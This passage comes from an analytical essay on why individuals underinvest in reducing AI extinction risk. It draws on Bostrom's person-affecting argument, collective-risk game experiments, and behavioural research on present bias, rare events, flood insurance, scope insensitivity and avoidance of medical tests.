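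That is a guess, but if most people don't want to live for 1,000 years, the hope of doing so doesn't explain why they ignore AI risk. A defender of the model could reply that people are confused about their own interests and would want the extra years if they thought clearly. Häggström calls this paternalism, and thinks it indefensible when it could mean accepting a 95% chance that everyone dies.

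Häggström also complains that Bostrom does not mention consent, which surgeons ask of their patients before they operate. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. The table of delays shows why this matters even if everyone is selfish. At a 20% risk, an 80-year-old who gets their way forces a 25-year-old to take a gamble that the 25-year-old would rather postpone for two decades. The 80-year-old can reply that a delay would impose on them, also without consent, a death that they might have avoided, so majority consent wouldn't satisfy both of them.

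Finally, Häggström accuses Bostrom of preparing an excuse, so that if anyone calls the conclusions reckless, he can say that they follow from the person-affecting view and are not his own recommendations. Another critic in the online discussion predicted that people would quote the paper in support of faster AI development and forget its limits. Bostrom replied there that ethics may be so complicated that its elements need to be studied one at a time.

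### Children and future generations

Most people aren't strict egoists, so they may want to delay superintelligence for other people's sake. An 80-year-old might give up her own chance of a cure so that her grandchildren face less risk. Bostrom answers that a 25-year-old might want superintelligence sooner for his parents' sake, and suggests that the two effects roughly cancel out. He gives no evidence that they are equally strong, and they cancel only if the people concerned are already alive. A woman who wants her grandchildren to have grandchildren has a further reason to wait, and concern for parents provides no matching reason to hurry.

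*Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance* describes a choice between having superintelligence now with a 50% risk of extinction and having it in 70 years with a 1% risk. A selfish 55-year-old may prefer to have it now, because she won't be alive in 70 years. Someone who counts all future generations would find that choice appalling. A reply to the post objected that this disagreement is about future people, not selfishness. That seems right, because an altruist who counts only people alive today would also see that most of them will be dead in 70 years, and might accept the 50% risk for their sake.

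Counting future people doesn't always make someone more cautious. Jones modelled a planner who gives much more weight to the future, and found that the acceptable existential risk falls if AI only raises incomes. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. But in this model, society either accepts AI now or never has it. If future generations could get the same benefits after a delay, a planner who cared about them would have a strong reason to wait until AI was safer.

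### Does behaviour show concern for the long-run future?

Readers of Bostrom's paper argued about whether ordinary people care about humanity's long-run future at all. One commenter on the forum LessWrong wrote that most people care strongly about it, though not very coherently. Critics of the paper pointed out that governments plan climate policy decades ahead and expect nuclear waste stores to last for centuries.

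Another commenter replied that almost every test of this claim seems to refute it. People save too little even for their own future, the commenter argued, they are having fewer children, and they argue about politics almost entirely in terms of people now alive. Climate change is the obvious exception, but even there people have put cheap fuel first. Bostrom similarly thought that "benefit current citizens" is a better description of what governments do than "benefit all possible future people", and noted that governments often leave debts for later generations to pay. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends.

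Small families and high emissions are weak evidence that people don't care about the distant future. A couple who have one child instead of three may care a great deal about the world that child will grow old in. Drivers may care about the year 2150 and still keep their cars, because one driver who gives up a car makes almost no difference to the climate. People contribute too little to public goods even when they want them, so what they spend on the distant future is a poor measure of how much they care about it.

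Surveys avoid that problem but measure only what people say. In a study that The Conversation (2026) describes, Americans on average felt at least some moral concern for people up to about 28 generations, or 700 years, ahead. They guessed that other Americans' concern would end about 175 years sooner. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) ran eight studies with 6,866 participants and found that roughly 20% showed concern for all possible future generations. These results suggest that some concern for the future is common, but for most people it has limits.

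Concern for future generations need not be strong to change the best launch date. One reader proposed modelling people who would give up 10% of their own expected life for the sake of those generations. In Bostrom's basic case, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, an egoist of average age would wait 9.4 years and accept a 19% risk. Someone willing to give up the 10% could wait nearly 20 years, which would cut the risk to about 6%.

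### Delaying AI and making it safer

These arguments can give an egoist, especially an old one, a reason to oppose a long delay. Bostrom adds that a pause might backfire if development moved to less careful countries or secret military projects, or if a temporary ban became permanent. A permanent ban would be the worst outcome short of extinction for anyone counting on AI to cure ageing.

Safety research helps even an impatient person, because it shortens the wait and lowers the risk. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50%, and that more money for research makes it fall by 50% a year instead of 10%. The average egoist would then wait 3.9 years instead of 9.4, and face a 3% risk at launch instead of 19%. Their life expectancy would rise from about 910 years to about 1,230. Hope for a cure might explain why someone opposes a pause, but not why they refuse to support safety research.

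The prospect of a very long life also makes safety more valuable. If Ruth expected to live 1,400 years after a successful launch and valued each year equally, survival would be worth 35 times as much to her as it is with 40 years left. In the optimistic case where $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the benefit to her of a $3 tax on every American would rise from $10,000 to $350,000. But if she alone donated a dollar, the added safety would still be worth less than a twentieth of a cent to her.

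## Experiments in which a group must pay to avoid a shared loss

Ruth gains so little by contributing her dollar because it will almost certainly change nothing. In a group of six, though, one person's money can easily decide whether everyone is safe. Experimenters have used groups of about that size to test whether people protect themselves when their own contribution matters, and many groups fail to.

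### The collective-risk game

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the standard version of this experiment in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Players in groups of six started with €40 each and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a joint account in each of ten rounds. The money in the account paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the players kept whatever they hadn't paid in. If it held less, the chance that they would lose everything they had left was 90% for some groups, 50% for others and 10% for the rest.

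| Chance of losing everything | Each player's money if all pay €20 | Average if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 |

When the risk is 10%, selfish players should keep their money. At 50%, paying is no better on average, though it suits people who dislike gambling. At 90%, paying leaves everyone far better off, yet only about half the groups reached the target.

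Many of the high-risk groups that failed came close to the target. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, point out that a near miss is the worst possible result. A group that raises €118 leaves each player with about €20 and a 10% chance of keeping it, worth €2 on average. Each would have averaged €4 if nobody had paid.

### Free riding and failed coordination

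Suppose Ruth is one of the six players, the risk is 90%, and she must decide between paying €20 and paying nothing. Her best choice depends on what the other five pay.

| Total from the other five | Ruth's average result if she pays €20 | If she pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| €120 | €20 | €40 |
| €100 | €20 | €4 |
| €60 | €2 | €4 |

A player can free-ride if the others reach the €120 target without her. If they raise only €60, she can't make up the difference even with all her money. But if they raise €100, her €20 is enough to reach the target, and paying it leaves her €16 better off on average.

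Six selfish players will therefore all pay if they expect one another to pay, and will all keep their money if they expect the others to keep theirs. Game theorists call both results Nash equilibria, because no player can do better by changing only their own choice. When nobody pays, the group has failed to coordinate, but nobody is free riding, since there are no contributions to benefit from. All six would prefer that everyone paid, but none of them gains by paying alone.

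Paying doesn't require much trust. If Ruth thinks the others will raise either exactly €100 or far too little, she should pay as long as she puts the chance of €100 above one in nine. If she is sure her money will decide the outcome, she should pay up to €36, because she would still have €4 left, which is as much as she could expect to keep if she paid nothing.

However, the ten rounds give players a reason to wait. Abou Chakra and Traulsen simulated a population in which players copied whichever strategies earned the most. When the risk was high, the most successful strategy was to pay nothing in the first five rounds and the maximum in the last five. If all six players do this, they reach the target exactly, but if one skips a single payment, the group fails. Real players who see an empty account after five rounds may also conclude that nobody else intends to pay. In Milinski's experiment,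 groups were typically behind schedule until the last few rounds, when the successful ones caught up.

### Unequal wealth and communication

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, ran the game with 240 students and a 50% risk of loss if a group missed the target. In half of the groups, a computer made three of the six players poorer by having them pay €4 in each of the first three rounds while the others paid nothing. Only two of ten unequal groups reached the target, compared with five of ten in which everyone had paid the same in those rounds. When players could announce twice during the game how much they planned to pay, six of ten unequal groups and seven of ten equal groups succeeded.

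The announcements were not binding, but players mostly kept to them. Equal groups promised an average of €29.60 for the last three rounds and paid €30. In the unequal groups, early payments by the rich also mattered. Rich players paid an average of €3.17 in the first round in which they had a choice if their group went on to succeed, and €2.06 if it failed. The poor had little to gain unless the rich paid more, since sharing the remaining cost equally would leave each poor player with €14, no more than they could expect if everyone stopped paying. Afterwards, 90% of the poor but only 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should pay more. Each version had only ten groups, so some of the differences in success may be due to chance.

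Some groups facing a 90% risk do better than Milinski's, half of which succeeded, even when their players start with unequal sums. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2018) ran the game at that risk with 324 visitors to a fair in Barcelona, aged 11 to 73. Every group reached the target, whether its players started with €40 each or with sums from €20 to €60. The poorest players gave about 71% of their money and the richest about 47%. The groups paid more than they needed to in the early rounds and stopped once they reached the target. The experimenters had promised to spend the money on planting trees nearby, which may have appealed to people more than a newspaper advertisement.

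Larger groups find the game harder. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), Wang, Jusup and colleagues varied group size among 351 students in China while keeping each player's fair share the same. The risk of loss if a group missed the target was 50%. In some groups, players could pause between rounds to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether they expected to reach the target, and see one another's anonymous answers.

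| Players in the group | Groups that succeeded without communication | With communication |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Just over 50% | Over 90% |
| 7 | Over 30% | 60% |
| 11 | About 10% | About 20% |

The last row is only weak evidence that communication helps, because just eight groups of 11 people played each version and the difference comes to about one group. But Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment twice, once with volunteers from 33 countries, and got similar results. Groups that couldn't communicate tended to give up when they fell behind. Groups that could communicate kept paying, and if they failed, it was usually by a small amount. Continuing to pay saved many groups but cost the others money, since narrowly missing the target is worse than paying nothing.

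### Uncertain deadlines and targets

Nobody knows when dangerous AI might arrive. *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of an unknown deadline on 246 people. The risk of loss was 90%, and the experiment didn't mention climate change. Eight of 12 groups succeeded when they knew the game would last ten rounds, nine of 14 when it could end from the eighth round, and seven of 15 when it could end from the sixth. These differences are small enough to be chance. Players who didn't know the deadline paid earlier but shared the cost less equally. In successful groups, the proportion of players who paid exactly half their money fell from 44% with a known deadline to 19% with the least certain one.

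Not knowing how much the group must contribute harms cooperation far more. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students into groups of ten. Players announced how much they planned to pay and then paid once, by buying chips. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each player in the group €0.05, but every player lost €15 if the group bought too few.

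When the players knew that they needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups succeeded. The other two failed because one player in each bought far fewer chips than promised. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, as all ten groups succeeded when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. But when the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, all ten groups suffered the loss. On average, these groups promised about 158 chips and bought 77. Ten more groups that knew neither the target nor the size of the loss also failed.

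The collapse happens because uncertainty about the target turns a coordination problem back into a free-rider problem. When Ruth knows the target, the chip that takes her group from 149 to 150 saves her €15. When the target could be anything from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to her. Every chip also earns her five cents, so she gets 20 cents for a chip that may cost her €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so all ten players would gain if they all bought more, but each does better by leaving it to the others.

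Not all uncertainty has this effect. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would cooperate if the range of possible targets was narrow and fail if it was wide, and the results strongly supported this. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) also tested the effect of unknown odds in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, which used a version of Milinski's game with 180 students. Some groups knew the target. For the others, it could be anything from €0 to €240. Some of these groups knew that every possible target was equally likely, while in the rest nobody knew the odds, because a student had chosen them without knowing what they were for. Groups that knew the target always reached it, those that knew only the odds did worse, and those that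 didn't know the odds had the most trouble. Early and believable commitments helped groups cope with the uncertainty.

Better information can come too late. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell studied 750 people in groups of five. Some groups expected to need between 50 and 150 tokens to avoid the loss, then learned halfway through that they would need about 150. They paid much more after the warning, but not significantly more in total than groups that had faced a target of 100 to 200 tokens from the start. In an earlier experiment by the same team, a warning more than doubled the chance of avoiding the loss when it narrowed the range by 90% without moving its centre, but had no effect when it narrowed the range by 70%. If the same is true of AI, an accident that merely makes the danger more obvious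 may not produce enough cooperation to prevent a larger one.

### Benefits for later people, and other dangers

In these experiments, the players who pay also avoid the loss. *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* (Jacquet 2013) describes an experiment that varied who benefited and when. Each player had €40 and could keep whatever they didn't pay in. A group that raised €120 also secured a bonus of €45 per member. Some groups would receive the bonus the next day and others seven weeks later. For the rest, the experimenters would use it to plant oak trees, which would benefit people decades later.

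The Max Planck Society's press release, *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013), reports that seven of ten groups succeeded when the bonus came the next day and four of ten when it came after seven weeks. None of the 11 tree-planting groups reached the target, although one raised €116. A strict egoist would have paid nothing for the trees, but these players paid an average of about €9.50 each, nearly a quarter of their money. They seem to have cared about something besides their own earnings, though perhaps only the warm glow of giving. They may also have thought that oak trees weren't worth the price. Hurlstone, Price and colleagues, in *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, found that messages about leaving a legacy made players more willing to pay to benefit later people.

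Ruth might think it pointless to pay for protection against AI when a stroke could kill her first. Luo, de Boer and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative climate action under background risk*, tested this kind of reasoning on 312 people. Any group that missed the target was certain to lose 90% of its remaining money, and in some groups the players also had a 20% chance of losing everything whatever they did. Economic theory suggested that this extra danger would make people more cautious and less willing to pay. But 15 of 17 groups met the target with the extra danger, the same as without it, and 17 of 18 met it when the experimenters raised the payouts to compensate for the danger. Luo and colleagues warn that cooperation was unusually easy in their version, because the penalty for failure was severe and the payments bought real carbon permits.

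### From six players to eight billion

Groups did best when they were small, could communicate, and knew both how much they had to raise and that they would probably lose nearly everything if they failed. People facing a risk from AI can communicate, but they number in the billions, disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and have not agreed on how much safety is enough.

Suppose that spending enough money on safety would remove the whole 5% risk of extinction that Ruth fears, and that the amount required is equally likely to be anything up to $50 billion. Her dollar then has a one in 50 billion chance of completing the required amount, so it lowers the risk by one in a trillion, the same as in the earlier $1 billion example.

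If everyone knew that the target was exactly $50 billion, Americans could meet it by paying $147 each. In theory, each would then have a selfish reason to pay, because if all the others did, the last $147 would remove a 5% risk of death, and removing that risk is worth $500,000 to the person paying. But the plan would fail if even one person didn't pay. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, two of the 200 players who knew the target fell far short of their promises. At that rate, 3.4 million of 340 million Americans would do the same. A practical plan would have to raise more than the target, and then each person could free-ride on the surplus.

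Ruth's 5% chance of an AI catastrophe is lower than the 10% at which players should keep their money. But players had to give up half of what they had, whereas the taxes considered earlier would cost each American far less than the safety was worth. The low probability is therefore a weaker reason not to pay for safety from AI. People may still treat 5% as too small to worry about, as they might in the game.

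The effect of the stakes is harder to judge. Players were risking about €40 that an experimenter had just given them, and people may be more careful with their lives. But the experimenters usually explained the rules and checked that players understood them, and players could see what others had paid. Ruth doesn't know what her neighbours give to AI safety, and many of them have probably never thought of it as something they could pay for.

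Distrust therefore can't explain why a selfish Ruth doesn't donate. Even if she were certain that everyone else would contribute, donating a dollar would still bring her almost no benefit. Distrust better explains inaction by governments and AI companies, since a handful of them could make a large difference to the risk and each may fail to act because it expects the others to carry on as before. They would still have to agree on how much safety is enough, and Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that they might promise a lot and deliver much less.

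Barrett and Dannenberg recommend treaties that work even if countries don't agree on where the danger point is. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries outside it, so once enough countries had joined, the others had a selfish reason to join too. An AI treaty might do the same by allowing only members to buy advanced chips. Governments that disagreed about the size of the risk could then still want to join, provided they trusted the other members to enforce the rule.

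## Experiments on delay, rare events, large numbers and unwelcome news

Players in the collective-risk games had to pay before the last round, and many knew the odds. Ruth has no deadline, has never seen an AI system kill anyone, finds eight billion deaths hard to imagine, and would rather read about something else. Psychologists and economists have studied each of these obstacles separately, mostly for money, floods and illness rather than AI.

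### Delay

If people discounted the future at a steady rate, a month's wait would matter as much to them next year as it does today. Present bias gives the present moment extra weight. In the standard model, as Collins explains in *Present bias*, a person multiplies everything in the future once by a factor β (beta), and then by a second factor, δ (delta), for each period of delay:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

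Here u₀ is what the person experiences now, u₁ is what they experience a month from now, and so on. If β is 1, there is no present bias.

Suppose a task takes Ruth 10 units of effort and yields a benefit of 15 a month later. Her β is 0.6, and δ is 1 to keep the sums simple. Doing the task today is worth −10 + 0.6 × 15 = −1, so she doesn't do it. Doing it next month is worth 0.6 × (−10 + 15) = 3, so she sincerely plans to. But when next month comes, the effort is immediate, doing the task is again worth −1, and she puts it off for another month.

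Most people are less biased than that. In *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang combined 86 studies and estimated β at about 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards, after correcting for selective reporting. The estimate for effort lies between the two.

With a β of 0.75, the task is worth doing today, since −10 + 0.75 × 15 = 1.25. But doing it next month seems better, at 0.75 × 5 = 3.75. If Ruth trusts herself to do it then, she will wait, and next month she will reason the same way. If she knows that she would keep putting it off, she will do it now, because 1.25 is better than nothing. Mild present bias can therefore cause endless delay in people who overestimate their future self-control, provided that waiting does them little harm. Ruth would stop waiting if a month's delay reduced the task's benefit by more than about 3.3 units.

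Emailing a politician about AI has no deadline, and waiting one more day hardly ever matters, so someone who thinks the email is worth sending could easily put it off for years. The model predicts that deadlines would help, as would letting people commit now to a donation that starts next month. The cost and the benefit of that donation both lie in the future, so β shrinks them by the same factor.

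Present bias discounts next month and 2050 by the same factor, β, so someone who dismisses AI risk because it is decades away must have a low δ. A strict egoist would keep a dollar that buys them only a thousandth of a cent's worth of safety even without present bias, so present bias can't explain that choice. Present bias would make Ruth reject a $3 tax that brings her $10,000 worth of safety only if her β were below 0.0003. It better explains why people who care about others and mean to do something leave their emails unsent.

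### Rare events

Ruth might also give a 5% risk less weight than it deserves. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, predicts the reverse. It holds that people choose as if small probabilities were larger than they are. In a 1992 version, the weight that a probability p receives is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Kahneman and Tversky estimated γ (gamma) at 0.69 for losses, which gives a 5% risk the weight of an 11% one. Removing a 5% risk should therefore seem more than twice as valuable as it is. A very slight reduction in the risk is overvalued by less, because around 5% the weight changes only about 1.4 times as fast as the probability. Ruth would value the safety her dollar buys at 1.4 thousandths of a cent instead of one thousandth, so she would still keep the dollar.

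Almost all the evidence for this theory came from experiments in which researchers told people the odds. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared 50 students who read the odds with 50 who had to discover them. The second group saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen. They could click each as often as they liked to see what it paid, then chose one to play for real money, at two cents a point.

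| Option | Alternative | Chose the option after reading the odds | After sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 points for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The choice in the first row resembles buying insurance, since the students could accept a small certain loss to avoid the risk of a larger one. Most of those who read the odds accepted the small loss, while most of those who sampled did not.

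One reason is that the students sampled very little, typically clicking about 15 times in all, or seven times per button. An outcome with a 10% chance on each click has a 48% chance of never appearing in seven clicks. In the second problem, 18 of the 25 students who sampled never saw the 32 points.

Barron and Ursino found that people gave rare events too little weight in their choices even when they had seen every possible outcome, so small samples can't be the whole explanation. Yet when asked to judge how likely the rare events were, people overestimated the probabilities. A person can therefore give a high figure for a risk and still behave as if it were negligible. Ruth's 5% may be a sincere answer and still have little influence on what she does.

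### Flood insurance as a field test

The students could lose less than a dollar, but floods put people's homes at risk. Insurance is also a useful comparison because it protects the buyer, who can't rely on the neighbours to pay for it.

The US government sells nearly all of the country's flood insurance. Wagner (2021), in *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance*, linked records of houses, policies and claims in 20 states on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. In high-risk zones, premiums averaged only about two-thirds of expected payouts, so the average homeowner would profit from buying insurance, yet more than 40% had none. Wagner estimated that only about half of homeowners would pay as much as their expected payout, although anyone who dislikes risk should pay more than that. She judged mistakes such as underestimating the risk to be a more important cause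 than other explanations, such as a lack of cash or the hope of a government rescue.

Homeowners can look up their flood risk on detailed public maps, but they seem to respond more to recent floods. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, found that after large floods in the United States, the number of flood insurance policies in flooded communities rose by as much as 9% and then declined. After nine years he could no longer detect any effect. Most of these places had decades of flood records, so one more flood added very little information about their future risk.

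A federal requirement accounts for part of the rise in flood insurance purchases after a flood. Resources' *Buying Flood Insurance after the Hurricane* points out that people in high-risk areas who receive federal disaster aid must then buy the insurance. But purchases also rose, by about a third as much, in communities that had escaped the flood and shared a television market with the victims, which the requirement can't easily explain. The increase there was no greater in places with a flood history like that of the flooded community, so viewers were probably reacting to what they saw on television rather than working out their own risk.

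Gallagher and Wagner disagree about the price of insurance. Gallagher says most homeowners pay 30–40% more than the rate that would cover their expected damage, which makes it easier to understand why some refuse to buy it. But his figure comes from the government's rules for setting prices nationwide, while Wagner compared premiums with claims in the most dangerous zones. Her result is therefore the stronger evidence that people neglect a risk to themselves.

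Nobody can have experienced extinction by AI, but people have plenty of experience of it not happening. Ruth may have used a chatbot every working day for two years without coming to harm, and she has lived through several predicted ends of the world. She is like a homeowner who has seen the flood map but has always had a dry basement. If people only read about the risk, prospect theory would predict too much worry.

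*Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries* (2016) notes that adding a description to people's own experience increases the influence of rare events mainly when they have little experience to rely on. So a warning about AI might have less effect on Ruth with every year that passes safely. If AI is like flooding, public concern will jump after a widely televised accident and fade over several years. A flood next door shows homeowners what could happen to them, but Quist observes in *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?*, a summary of a book by the journalist Bryan Walsh, that people have no such memories to draw on for threats of extinction.

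### Large numbers

Ruth might still act for the sake of the other people who would die, if she felt the difference between a thousand deaths and a billion. William Desvousges and colleagues ran the best-known study of scope insensitivity in the early 1990s. They asked people in shopping malls how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group read that the money would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The groups' average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

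Exxon, which was facing claims over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, sponsored the research, and defenders of such surveys attacked it. The economist Michael Hanemann pointed out that the questionnaire had also described the birds as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the population, so people who thought in percentages would have seen three similar, tiny numbers. In a 1997 review, Richard Carson found that most surveys that tested for a response to scope detected one. The bird study therefore exaggerates the problem if it suggests that people ignore numbers altogether, though a detectable response can still be far less than proportional.

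The psychologist Paul Slovic argues that concern for victims can fall as their number rises, sometimes with just a second victim. He calls this psychic numbing. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic, people who had just earned $5 gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who read both Rokia's story and the statistics gave $1.43.

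In 2023, Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated that experiment with about 1,000 people and found no sign that people gave more in response to an identified victim than to statistics. The claim that large numbers reduce concern is therefore doubtful. There is better evidence that concern grows much more slowly than the number of victims, which is enough to undermine the altruistic case for giving.

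In the optimistic example, a dollar from Ruth does $3,400 worth of good for Americans because it makes 340 million people very slightly safer. Suppose instead that 340 million deaths feel no worse to her than 1,000. Even if she cared about each of those thousand people as much as herself, lowering the risk by one in a trillion would be worth only a cent to her:

1,000 × $10 million ÷ 1 trillion = $0.01.

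She could be generous to people in front of her and still have no reason to give the dollar. Campaigners sometimes try to correct this with arithmetic. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, a page from PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, says that a 1% chance of eight billion deaths should matter as much as the certain death of 80 million people. Someone who barely distinguishes 80 million deaths from 80,000 won't find that persuasive. The page also suggests making the danger personal by mentioning friends and family, which avoids large numbers but leaves out most of the lives that make the dollar worth giving.

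### Unwelcome news

People sometimes refuse important, easily obtained information because they fear bad news. Testing for Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disease that usually begins in middle age and is always fatal, is a clear example. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the mutation that causes it, and since 1993 a blood test has been able to show whether they do.

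Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, examined records of 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk of Huntington's disease and had not taken the genetic test for it when they joined a study. Only about 7% took the test over the next ten years, although the laboratory fee was $200–300. In Britain, Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016), in *22 years of Predictive Testing*, estimated that 17.4% of people with a 50% risk of having inherited the disease had taken the test by 2014.

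Many of the untested people in Oster's study were also far too hopeful. A clinician examined them about once a year for signs of the disease but didn't tell them the result. Among those with unmistakable signs, the average person put their chance of carrying the gene at 52%, and 11% said they had no chance of carrying it. Untested people also made decisions as if they were healthy. Those who knew they had the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as those who knew they didn't, but people who were unsure mostly behaved like those who knew they were free of it.

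Oster and colleagues explain this with a model in which people get some of their wellbeing from looking forward to the future, and can believe what they like until they take the test. Let p be the chance of having the gene, δ the importance of looking forward (a different δ from the one in the model of delay), Ω (omega) the harm from making a healthy person's plans when one is ill, and C the cost of the test. For someone who would otherwise assume they were healthy, the value of the test is

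p × (Ω − δ) − C.

If the news is bad, the test saves them from making the wrong plans but takes away their hope. If p is 0.5, Ω is 0.4 and δ is 0.3, the test is worth 0.05 before its cost, on a scale where a healthy life with the right plans scores 1, so a little inconvenience is enough to put them off. If hope matters more than good plans, they will refuse the test even if it is free. The model also correctly predicts that people are more likely to take the test as their risk rises.

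Brain damage may account for some of the most extreme optimism, because Huntington's disease can damage the parts of the brain that let people recognise their own symptoms. *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* (Klinowski and Paulsen, 2013) cites a study in which half of the gene carriers who developed visible symptoms didn't notice them at first. It also points out that, in Oster's data, people with the most obvious symptoms were the most likely to say they had no chance of carrying the gene. The model can't explain this, since it predicts that false hope will give way when the risk is high enough. Brain damage doesn't account for the low rate of testing among people without the gene, however, who make up about half of those at risk.

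Avoiding the test may also be reasonable. *The choice not to undergo genetic testing for Huntington disease* (Anderson et al., 2019) reports a survey of 733 people from the same research project. In it, 66% gave the lack of an effective treatment as a major reason, and 66% said that they couldn't undo the knowledge. Few complained about the length or burden of the testing process (HealthDay, 2019). People seem more willing to be tested when medicine can do more for them. Oster and colleagues cite testing rates of about 60% for breast and ovarian cancer genes and 40% for colon cancer among people with a family history. But those tests are also less frightening, because a bad result doesn't make the disease certain.

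For Ruth, learning about AI risk is more like the Huntington's test than the cancer tests. If she read for a month and concluded that the risk was 10% instead of 5%, she would lose some peace of mind and could do almost nothing to protect herself. In the model, her Ω is close to zero, so she is better off hoping. This is close to Caplan's rational irrationality, except that Ruth's comfort comes from expecting a long life. The model predicts that frightening people about AI will make many of them avoid the subject unless they also hear of something effective they can do.

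Nobody has shown that this is why most people ignore AI risk, but at least one pioneer of modern AI has given it as his own reason. PauseAI quotes Yoshua Bengio explaining why he took so long to worry about the risk: "I didn't want to think too much about it". He found it hard to accept that his life's work might be dangerous, a problem most people don't have. PauseAI also treats ridicule and disbelief as symptoms of denial, but it offers no way to tell someone in denial from someone who has read the arguments and found them weak.

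### Optimism and the fear of death

In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked students to compare their chances of various misfortunes with those of their classmates, and on average they thought themselves safer. They can't all have been right, but the result is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn pointed out in 2011 that most people do have a below-average risk of a rare misfortune if a few people have a very high one. If 5% of a class carry a gene that always causes a disease, and nobody else can get the disease, the other 95% are safer than average.

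This kind of optimism, whatever its size, can explain little of people's neglect of extinction. A smoker can believe that cancer happens to other smokers, but Ruth can't believe that she will survive an event that kills everyone. She can only be optimistic that it won't happen, or hope that it comes after her death.

According to terror management theory, people protect themselves from the knowledge that they will die by clinging to their culture's values, which give them a sense of lasting purpose. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about dental pain. Those who wrote about death are then expected to defend their country or religion more strongly. If the theory is right, a warning that AI could kill everyone might make people defend their faith in technology or God instead of doing anything about AI.

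The central finding has replicated poorly. For Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff's *Many Labs 4* (2019), 21 American laboratories tested more than 2,200 people and found little or no sign that thinking about death made them more patriotic. Advice from the original researchers made no difference. One of those researchers had warned against running the study around the 2016 presidential election, so unusual politics may have interfered. But *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports another failure to replicate, with participants in Norway and the United States.

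A more basic part of the theory did replicate, though the effect was small. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had 22 laboratories in 11 countries test whether writing about death makes people think about death. Participants completed words such as COFF_ _, which can become "coffee" or "coffin". Six of the words could be completed in a way related to death, and participants who had written about dying completed an average of 0.17 more of them that way than other participants did. The difference was largest immediately after the writing, although the theory says that people suppress such thoughts at first.

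Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, reviewed more than 600 studies and concluded that some of the effects are real, but many may be spurious. They advised future researchers to expect a correlation of about 0.18, which means the death reminder would account for roughly 3% of the variation in people's responses. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) suggests that their review may be the end of terror management theory. Even if some of the effects are real, they are too small and unreliable to explain why most people do nothing about AI.

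### Neglecting oneself and neglecting others

Uninsured homeowners and people who decline the Huntington's test aren't waiting for someone else to act. Delay, past experience without harm and the wish to avoid bad news can all lead people to neglect risks that they alone bear, as Ruth does when she skips her pills. Scope insensitivity can't explain her neglect, because she doesn't need to grasp large numbers to value her own life.

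These causes of self-neglect explain less about AI than about flooding. People refuse flood insurance even though it is a bargain, but donating a dollar to AI safety is worth less than a dollar to Ruth even if she judges the risk correctly. The causes matter more for the $3 tax, which would be a bargain for her. The tax would be worth $10 to her even if she gave the danger only a thousandth of the weight it deserves, so ordinary present bias is much too weak to make her oppose it. She would have to treat the risk as zero or never think about it, and years of safe experience or a dislike of frightening news could lead her to do either.

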